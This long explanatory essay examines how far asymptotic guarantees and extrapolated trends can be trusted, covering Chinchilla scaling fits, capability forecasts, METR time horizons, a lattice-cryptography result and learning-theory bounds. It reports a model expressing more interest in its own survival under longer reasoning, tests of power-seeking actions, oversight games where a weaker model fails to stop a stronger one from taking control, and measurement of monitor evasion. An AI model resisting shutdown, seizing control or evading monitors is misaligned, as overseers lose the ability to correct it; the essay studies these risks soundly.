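The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They recorded each model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then fitted the formula

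L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents set how fast they shrink. If α is 0.35, ten times as many parameters cut the first penalty by a factor of 2.2. The formula has a limit, two constants and two rates of convergence, as a detailed convergence theorem would, but nobody has proved any of them. Even E is an estimate, made from models whose losses are all well above it.

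Developers use the formula to divide a fixed amount of computation, about 6·N·D operations, between a larger model and more data. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan implied that with 100 times more computation, the model should be 29 times larger but trained on only 3.5 times more text. Many of the study's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend didn't hold for the larger models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. They found that model size and the amount of text should each grow about tenfold.

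They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with as much computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. One of the three methods behind the prediction extrapolated successfully over a long range, from training budgets that stopped at about 1/190 of Chinchilla's.

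### Two fits to the same data

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. The two results are:

Original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The constants look very different, and B is five times larger in the refit. Here is the loss each curve predicts for three training runs:

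| Training run | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens (inside the data) | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 10 trillion parameters, 216 trillion tokens | 1.743 | 1.844 |

Within the range of the data, the curves agree to within 0.001. They differ by 0.10 in the last row, which is the largest run for which Hoffmann and colleagues published a projection. According to the refit, a model of that size has a loss only 0.026 above the lowest possible value of 1.817, so the disagreement is almost four times the improvement still available from further scaling. The original curve drops below that minimum at around 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

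The original fit was off because the fitting software stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining errors look small enough to ignore. They later confirmed this. The same problem made the error bars far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the reported precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

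The curves also imply different optimal ratios of training data to model size, with the original fit giving about 70 tokens per parameter for a compute budget like Chinchilla's and the refit about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 20 because their other two methods supported it. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the optimal ratio is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is computation. For every millionfold increase in computation, it rises 3.3-fold with the original exponents but falls by about 30 per cent with the refitted ones. Even the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ operations.

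### Testing a fit outside its range

A better check is to fit the formula only to the smaller runs and see how well it predicts the largest ones. Li and Maddison (2026) did this with the Chinchilla data in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. The formula described the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse when the largest held-out run used 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit, and worse again as the gap grew.

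Li and Maddison suggest a reason. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the Chinchilla formula is an asymptotic approximation that leaves out the noise from training on small batches of data, and that noise behaves differently in different regimes. Their own formula includes the noise and predicted the loss of models trained with up to 1,000 times more computation than those used to fit it. But their largest run used about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of 10²⁶.

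A close fit to the known data is also weak evidence of accuracy far beyond that data. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation in loss, yet its error far outside the fitted range is more than six times its error inside. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the statistician Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect" to scaling laws. The term describes cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well.

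Long extrapolations can succeed when developers keep the data, architecture and training method the same. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes how OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Forecasting next year's models is harder because developers will have changed the method by then.

### When the constants change

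*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula to models trained on C4, a different collection of web text, and requires the two exponents to be equal. The fit gives E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and exponents of 0.353. These values don't contradict the earlier ones, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

Training methods also improve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of different years from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If the gains multiply, someone who kept the 2019 constants would overestimate the computation needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

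Small experiments may understate these gains. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in which a new architecture improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations but 4 at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested it only on small runs might discard it.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. So a forecaster who had known exactly how much computation Anthropic would use, but had kept the constants from a few years earlier, would have expected much weaker models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so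 a legal limit set at that level would have allowed them.

A trend in the loss can also bend suddenly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which measured how well the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and risks, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the first rate and 15 months at the second.

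Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. So people who said in late 2025 that pretraining (the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text) had stalled at OpenAI described the data correctly, but those who expected it to stay stalled were wrong. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the same measurements to argue against that expectation.

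Extending the steep line calls for as much caution as extending the flat one. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the fall came from catching up and won't be repeated. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set is small and that the early models split text into tokens differently.

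### From loss to behaviour

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show what a model can do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects to a shared limit based on this measure because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. The same number would therefore mean different things at the two companies.

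Scaling trends are hard to extend partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the task 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the task, and a forecaster who has measured only the task sees almost no improvement until the jump begins.

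Later training, especially reinforcement learning, also changes behaviour, and the pretraining loss doesn't reflect those changes. oaoage's Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's article. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A limit based on the loss would therefore have stopped the lower-scoring GPT-4.5 before o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

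Even within pretraining, the link between scale and particular abilities is unreliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how models' scores on specific tasks change with scale, and found a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as using a different validation dataset, could change the trend completely.

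Some trends reverse. GPT-4's technical report includes a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at it, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right, the opposite of what extending the trend would have predicted. Jacob Springer and colleagues found a reversal for the worse in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They compared two versions of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were taught to follow instructions, the version trained on more tokens did more than 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks. Gao and colleagues showed that reward models can produce a similar rise and fall.

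Longer reasoning usually improves answers to hard questions, but not always. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. One task asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but adds an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple. As they reasoned longer, Claude models became more distracted by such details, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted them but relied too much on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer. The researchers designed these tasks to elicit failures, so the results show that the trend can reverse, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

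In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues separated consistent mistakes from those that vary between attempts at the same problem. In all the tasks and frontier models they measured, longer reasoning went with a larger share of inconsistent mistakes. They take this as a sign that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion is itself an extrapolation, and it also depends on the effect of model size, which varied between experiments.

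It is still possible to forecast abilities roughly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) tested six methods on past data, then predicted scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It estimated models' future ratings in a public chatbot contest from their release dates and converted those ratings into benchmark scores. The forecast was 87 per cent for the best agents and 54 per cent for agents without special tuning. By the end of 2025, the best published score was about 81 per cent, and models run in a deliberately simple agent had passed 70 per cent. The forecast was somewhat too high for the first group and too low for the second, but it was far closer than a forecast of no further progress would have been.

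Experts who rely on judgement have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021, forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent in March 2022, passing the second forecast more than a year early.

### Does oversight keep up?

The debate theorems describe ideal players. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues instead measured how often a weaker model manages to supervise a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between the two, with ratings like those of chess players. If the stronger side is rated g points higher, the weaker side wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(g/400)), so a gap of 400 points leaves it about a 9 per cent chance.

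A model's skill at an oversight game may rise faster or slower than its general ability. Engels and colleagues fit this relationship with a line that is flat at each end, for models too weak to play and for models that have mastered the game. If skill at the game rises half as fast as general ability, a 400-point gap in general ability becomes a 200-point gap in the game, and the overseer's chance of winning improves to 24 per cent.

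They also studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's role gives it a 400-point advantage, so that it has a 91 per cent chance of beating an equally strong model. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points have a 58 per cent chance of both succeeding, but four steps of 100 points have only a 52 per cent chance of all succeeding.

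For a general gap of 400 points, the fitted curves gave these chances of success:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberately planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a stronger adviser from taking control | 9.4% |

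The rates fall further as the gap grows. They are alarming if the games resemble real oversight, but the resemblance is weak. Engels and colleagues checked the theory on a version of the game Nim and fitted the four games to language models available at the time, none of them far beyond human ability. The curve for superhuman systems depends on where the flat stretches lie, and the data can't locate one that no model has reached. Real overseers can also inspect a system's internal workings, limit its access or turn it off, which improves their chances.

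A similar curve for current safety measures would be useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set a goal of establishing scaling laws for automated monitors, the programs that watch what AI systems do. Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI development, as oaoage reports, also calls for regularly measuring how well models can evade monitoring. Those measurements would cover the actual monitors, and researchers could quickly test a forecast based on them against a new model.

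### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer might test a model on 1,000 questions, see no harmful answers, and then release it to people who ask it a billion. The test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.3 per cent. A rate of 0.3 per cent would mean three million harmful answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to each test question, even if it never does so during the test. The probability might be one in a billion for one question and one in a million for another. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of questions.

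The method uses extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few standard distributions. If p is the highest probability among n questions, the method predicts that −log p shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third for each tenfold increase in n, the highest probability will be 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 questions and about 1.7 per cent among a million.

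Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on up to 1,000 times more questions than they had used to make them. The behaviours included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. In the misuse tests, 86 per cent of forecasts of the worst question's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because they predicted results on unseen data and then checked them.

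The method is still an extrapolation, and extreme value theory is itself a set of theorems about the limit of very large samples. If the exponent in the example shrank by a quarter per step instead of a third, the worst of a million questions would have a probability of only 0.3 per cent. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones also extends the trend by a factor of a million, 1,000 times further than the tests did. And the real questions may not resemble the test questions, because attackers search for the worst ones.

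### The length of task an AI can finish

METR's best-known trend is in the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR measures length by how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour for the best model. Horizons for 80 per cent success were about a fifth as long.

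A seven-month doubling time implied a time horizon of a little over three hours by February 2026, and the faster four-month doubling time that METR had noticed in the most recent models implied eight hours. That month, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, higher than both trends implied. People who had called the trend a fluke of the chosen tasks, or expected it to flatten, predicted less accurately than those who extended it.

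By then the measurement had become very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could do nearly every task METR had. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month of 167 hours in 19 months from the bottom of that interval and in 3 months from the top. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

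The speed of the trend has changed as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that METR's trend became 40 per cent faster in October 2024, and that a broader index of capabilities became 90 per cent faster in April 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

People also disagree about what the horizon measures. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's long tasks tend to need more specialised knowledge than its short ones, so the horizon reflects coding skill and expertise as well as the ability to stay on course for a long time. A model could therefore get a longer horizon without getting better at staying on course.

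### Exponential or faster?

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, because a person who can complete a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. Suppose the next doubling takes about four months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the formula gives an infinite horizon.

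After one year, the exponential trend multiplies the horizon by 8 and the faster trend multiplies it by about 10. METR's error bars are far too wide to distinguish the two. After three years, the factors are 512 and nearly four million. The two curves are as hard to distinguish in the data as the two Chinchilla fits, but they diverge much faster.

On the faster curve, the 40 months depend only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten, so a model with a one-second horizon would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a ten-hour horizon. The blogger titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027* on similar grounds in 2025. Progress may still accelerate, but the date in such a forecast depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and very little on how capable today's models are.

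In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project called the weaknesses of extrapolating the time-horizon trend "huge" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The forecasters began to use other evidence, mainly how much AI speeds up software engineers.

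### The revision of November 2026

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. That was their single most likely year at the time, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers was late 2029. He then moved it to mid-2028.

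The largest revision followed a METR study of research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the same calculation gives factors from 1.2 to 2.4 for that range.

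The group's own model had failed badly. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November. All the forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

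Their separate methods give different dates for the first milestone:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, keeping only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of each capability gain on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
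| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods would be, because several of these methods use METR's estimate and most use data from one company. The earliest date also comes from the model whose prediction had just been wrong. Keeping only its runs that match the new observation means relying on the small fraction that happened to be right, and the forecasters couldn't say with confidence why the rest were wrong.

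The underlying estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's published chart of capability scores with different trend lines. The points fit both a steady acceleration and a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If much of the recent gain was a single jump, extending a trend line fitted through it will overestimate later scores.

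Even so, most forecasting errors since 2024 have underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters made this error when they extended METR's original line, expected pretraining to stay flat or trusted the AI Futures Project's August model. That is a reason to take the new dates seriously, though they may overestimate the pace. If human researchers are still indispensable at the end of 2027, four of the five methods in the table will have given dates that were too early, and only the one based on staff estimates could still be right.

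## How much should a researcher discount such a guarantee?

Discounting a guarantee means giving it less weight than its wording suggests, because the constant, the rate or the untested range may make it useless for the system at hand. Cryptographers and learning theorists have made this judgement for decades and have found ways to rely less on guesswork.

### Putting the constants back into cryptography

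An encryption scheme has a security parameter n, usually the length of its key in bits. Under the asymptotic definition, the scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible chance of breaking it, which means the chance eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c as n grows. A scheme could meet this definition even if anyone could break it at every key length below a million bits, so the definition gives a bank no assurance about its 2,048-bit keys.

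From 1994, Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others developed an alternative called concrete security. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most t steps succeeds with probability above ε. Most security proofs show how to turn an attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard. A concrete proof also states how much running time this conversion adds and how much success probability it loses.

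Bellare and Rogaway's 1996 paper on digital signatures shows why the loss matters. In the first method they studied, the signer hashes a message and then applies RSA, a widely used public-key system. They proved that an attacker who can forge a signature with probability ε can be used to break RSA with probability about ε/q, where q is the number of hashes the attacker computes plus the number of signatures it sees. The factor of q is harmless asymptotically, but if an attacker can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes and the chance of breaking RSA in that time is 2⁻⁶¹, the proof only limits the chance of forgery to one half. Bellare and Rogaway then had the signer mix random bits into each message, and proved a bound with almost no loss. Both methods are equally secure by the asymptotic standard, so that standard would have given nobody a reason to look for the second.

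Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised the way cryptographers use such proofs since 2004. They put the recommended settings for a well-known random bit generator into its security theorem, and found that the theorem guaranteed protection only against attackers who ran for a tiny fraction of one step. They also objected that even concrete definitions cover attack programs that exist mathematically but nobody knows how to find. A proof with explicit constants can also be wrong. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in Bellare and Rogaway's 1994 proof for a popular encryption method. Other researchers repaired the proof for RSA, but with a looser bound.

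A loose bound can come from a weak proof or from a weak scheme. Nobody has found an attack that exploits the factor of q in the signature example, and Jean-Sébastien Coron showed in 2000 that most of it was unnecessary. But in 2011 Sanjit Chatterjee, Menezes and Palash Sarkar described a case where an attacker can exploit the lost factor. Suppose 2²⁰ people each have an 80-bit key for authenticating messages. An attacker trying to find any one of those keys needs only about 2⁶⁰ guesses rather than 2⁸⁰, and that saving of 2²⁰ is exactly the factor the proof loses when it goes from one user to many.

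### The lattice attack of November 2026

A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption in use today, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both depend on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes the systems faster. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

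On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices. According to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the results and AI models wrote the machine-checked proofs. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The quasi-polynomial function n^(log₂ n), for example, eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. When n is a million, n^(log₂ n) has about 120 digits and 2ⁿ has about 300,000.

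Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to the US government and to independent cryptographers, some of whom belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, apart from polynomial factors, as

n^(poly(k)·log n),

where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k is fixed, this becomes n^(O(log n)), and the dependence on k disappears into the constant. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote about the attack before the paper was out and described it simply as quasi-polynomial, with constants apparently too bad for practical use. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes his later update, which adds that the cost is also exponential in a polynomial of k, and that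 the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version of either standard. By comparison, NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key is to guess.

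An invented formula shows how the attack can be better in the limit but much worse at the sizes people use. Suppose known attacks take 2^(nk/4) operations, which roughly matches NIST's targets for ML-KEM, and the new one takes n^(k⁵·log₂ n). The first three rows of this table have the block sizes and numbers of blocks of ML-KEM's three versions:

| Block size n | Blocks k | Known attacks | New attack (invented formula) |
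|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 2¹²⁸ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ |
| 256 | 3 | 2¹⁹² | 2¹⁵⁵⁵² |
| 256 | 4 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |
| 16,384 | 2 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2⁶²⁷² |

The new attack is faster than the known attacks only in the last row, where the blocks are 64 times larger than in ML-KEM. Adding blocks, as the real standards do, makes it slower relative to the known attacks. But if somebody improved the k⁵ in this formula to k, the new attack would take 2¹²⁸, 2¹⁹² and 2²⁵⁶ operations in the first three rows, the same as the known attacks. For any fixed k, the running time would still be n^(O(log n)), so the asymptotic summary would not change.

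The result does not break any encryption now in use. Ryan advised organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, and a cryptographer at the University of Auckland told News Wire that the finding had been over-hyped. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

But the result does weaken the long-term case for them. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind both standards, though it still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer operations. It also advises organisations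 to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly.

I think this advice is right. Practical attacks on structured lattices had mostly ignored the structure, and cryptographers estimated the difficulty as if the structure didn't help an attacker. Anthropic's theorem shows that it does help at some size. Today's best attack takes as much computation as before, but there is less reason to expect that to last. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so waiting for a practical attack would be far worse than preparing for one. In 2022, Aaronson asked why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for less structure. Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

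Other asymptotic attacks give less cause for concern. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, attacks a version of the problem without the structure in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). This is subexponential because ln ln n tends to infinity, but ln ln n is only 1.9 when n is a thousand and 2.6 when n is a million. It doesn't reach twice its value at a thousand until n is about 5 × 10²⁰. The analysis also doesn't apply directly to ML-KEM.

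A proof that a design fails at enormous sizes deserves more attention from alignment researchers than a proof that it becomes safe there. In cryptography, an attack with a huge constant may be impractical now, but people keep working on attacks, so it can become practical. NIST wants cryptographers to revise their projections because AI is making the tools of analysis more capable. A safety guarantee with a huge constant may improve too, but it protects nobody in the meantime.

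### How learning theorists got useful bounds

For many years, learning theorists had the opposite problem to the cryptographers. Their bounds on a neural network's probability of error had explicit constants, but for real networks the bounds came out above 1.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, eventually fixed this for some networks. The learner chooses a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. If it trains on m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

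true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)].

Here KL is the divergence, in nats, of the learner's final distribution from a prior fixed before training. It measures how much the learner took from the data, so the bound is tighter for a network that ends closer to the prior.

Storing each of a network's 471,000 parameters in 32 bits takes about 10 million nats. With 55,000 training examples, the square root is about 9.7, so the bound is vacuous. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a network of this size to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They centred the prior on the network's random weights before training, then searched for a distribution of networks around the trained one that made the bound as small as possible. Many nearby networks worked almost as well, so they didn't have to specify the weights precisely, and KL fell to about 5,000 nats.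 With a slightly sharper formula, they proved that the error was at most about 16 per cent, when it was actually about 3 per cent. When they trained a network on random labels, the bound was 1.35, which is too high to guarantee anything, as it should be for random labels.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2023. They trained a model the size of the smaller versions of GPT-2 in a way that let them compress it heavily, and proved that its loss on new text was at most about 12.1 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 possible tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, while an ordinary model of that size gets between 4 and 5. They also proved that their model's first choice of next token was wrong at most about 96 per cent of the time.

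In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters by counting tokens, instead of documents, as data. A rough calculation with the formula above shows why this helps. At 2 bits each, 70 billion parameters come to about 97 billion nats, and with 2 trillion training tokens the square root is only 0.16. But the tokens in a document depend on each other, so the extension needed a different theorem, which bounds something else, the model's average error on fresh next tokens in contexts that were already in the training data, not in new ones.

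The bound is no longer vacuous, but it is far from a safety guarantee. With an uncertainty of 0.16, a researcher can't distinguish a model that fails once in ten attempts from one that fails once in a million. The same model would need about 5 × 10²² tokens to reduce the square root to one in a million. Marc Finzi and colleagues reported in 2025 that these bounds get tighter when model size and training data increase together, but the bounds still describe average error on familiar text.

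Another approach is to prove a guarantee about a single trained network. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy, which was about 99.9 per cent on average. Gross and colleagues then wrote shorter proofs that used their knowledge of how the networks work. One type, whose length grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position, guaranteed about 98 per cent accuracy. A shorter type guaranteed about 83 per cent, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed much less.

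These compact proofs have no hidden constant, and researchers can measure how much the guarantee loosens as the proof gets shorter. For proofs of the same length, a more accurate understanding of the network gave a better guarantee. The main obstacle is that every simplification leaves a small error with no pattern to it, and the guarantee has to hold even if all these errors have the same sign. If there are 100 errors, each of size 0.1 with a random sign, they typically add up to about 1, but the worst case is 10. The problem gets worse in larger networks, which have more parts to simplify.

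### From a theorem to a decision

Bellare and Rogaway stated the loss in a proof explicitly, and Dziugaite and Roy measured a particular network instead of bounding the worst one, as earlier theorists had. An alignment researcher can do something similar with any asymptotic guarantee. Suppose a theorem bounds an AI agent's probability of taking an unauthorised action at its t-th decision by C/√t, with C unspecified, and a company wants to let the agent make a billion decisions managing customer accounts.

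A researcher can start by restating the theorem in units of harm, because a rate that tends to zero can still add up to a large total. Over a billion decisions, the expected number of unauthorised actions is at most about 63,000·C. If one in 10,000 of them permanently destroys records, the expected number of such losses is at most about six when C is 1. The company can compare six losses with the benefits of using the agent, which it can't do with "O(1/√t)".

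The next step is to find out what the constant depends on, since it may grow with something the theorem treats as fixed. In the lattice attack this was the number of blocks, and in the bounds for agents that ask a mentor, it was the number of measurements that describe a situation. Perhaps C is the square root of the number of kinds of account. If the company adds a new kind for every 1,000 decisions, C grows as √(t/1,000), which cancels the improvement. The bound then stays at about 3 per cent per decision instead of falling to zero.

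The next step is to estimate the crossover point, before which the asymptotic guarantee helps little. If the company can tolerate one unauthorised action per million decisions, the bound reaches that level at 10¹²·C² decisions. That is a thousand times longer than the planned run when C is 1, and ten million times longer when C is 100. The agent may become safe much sooner, but the company would need other evidence to show it.

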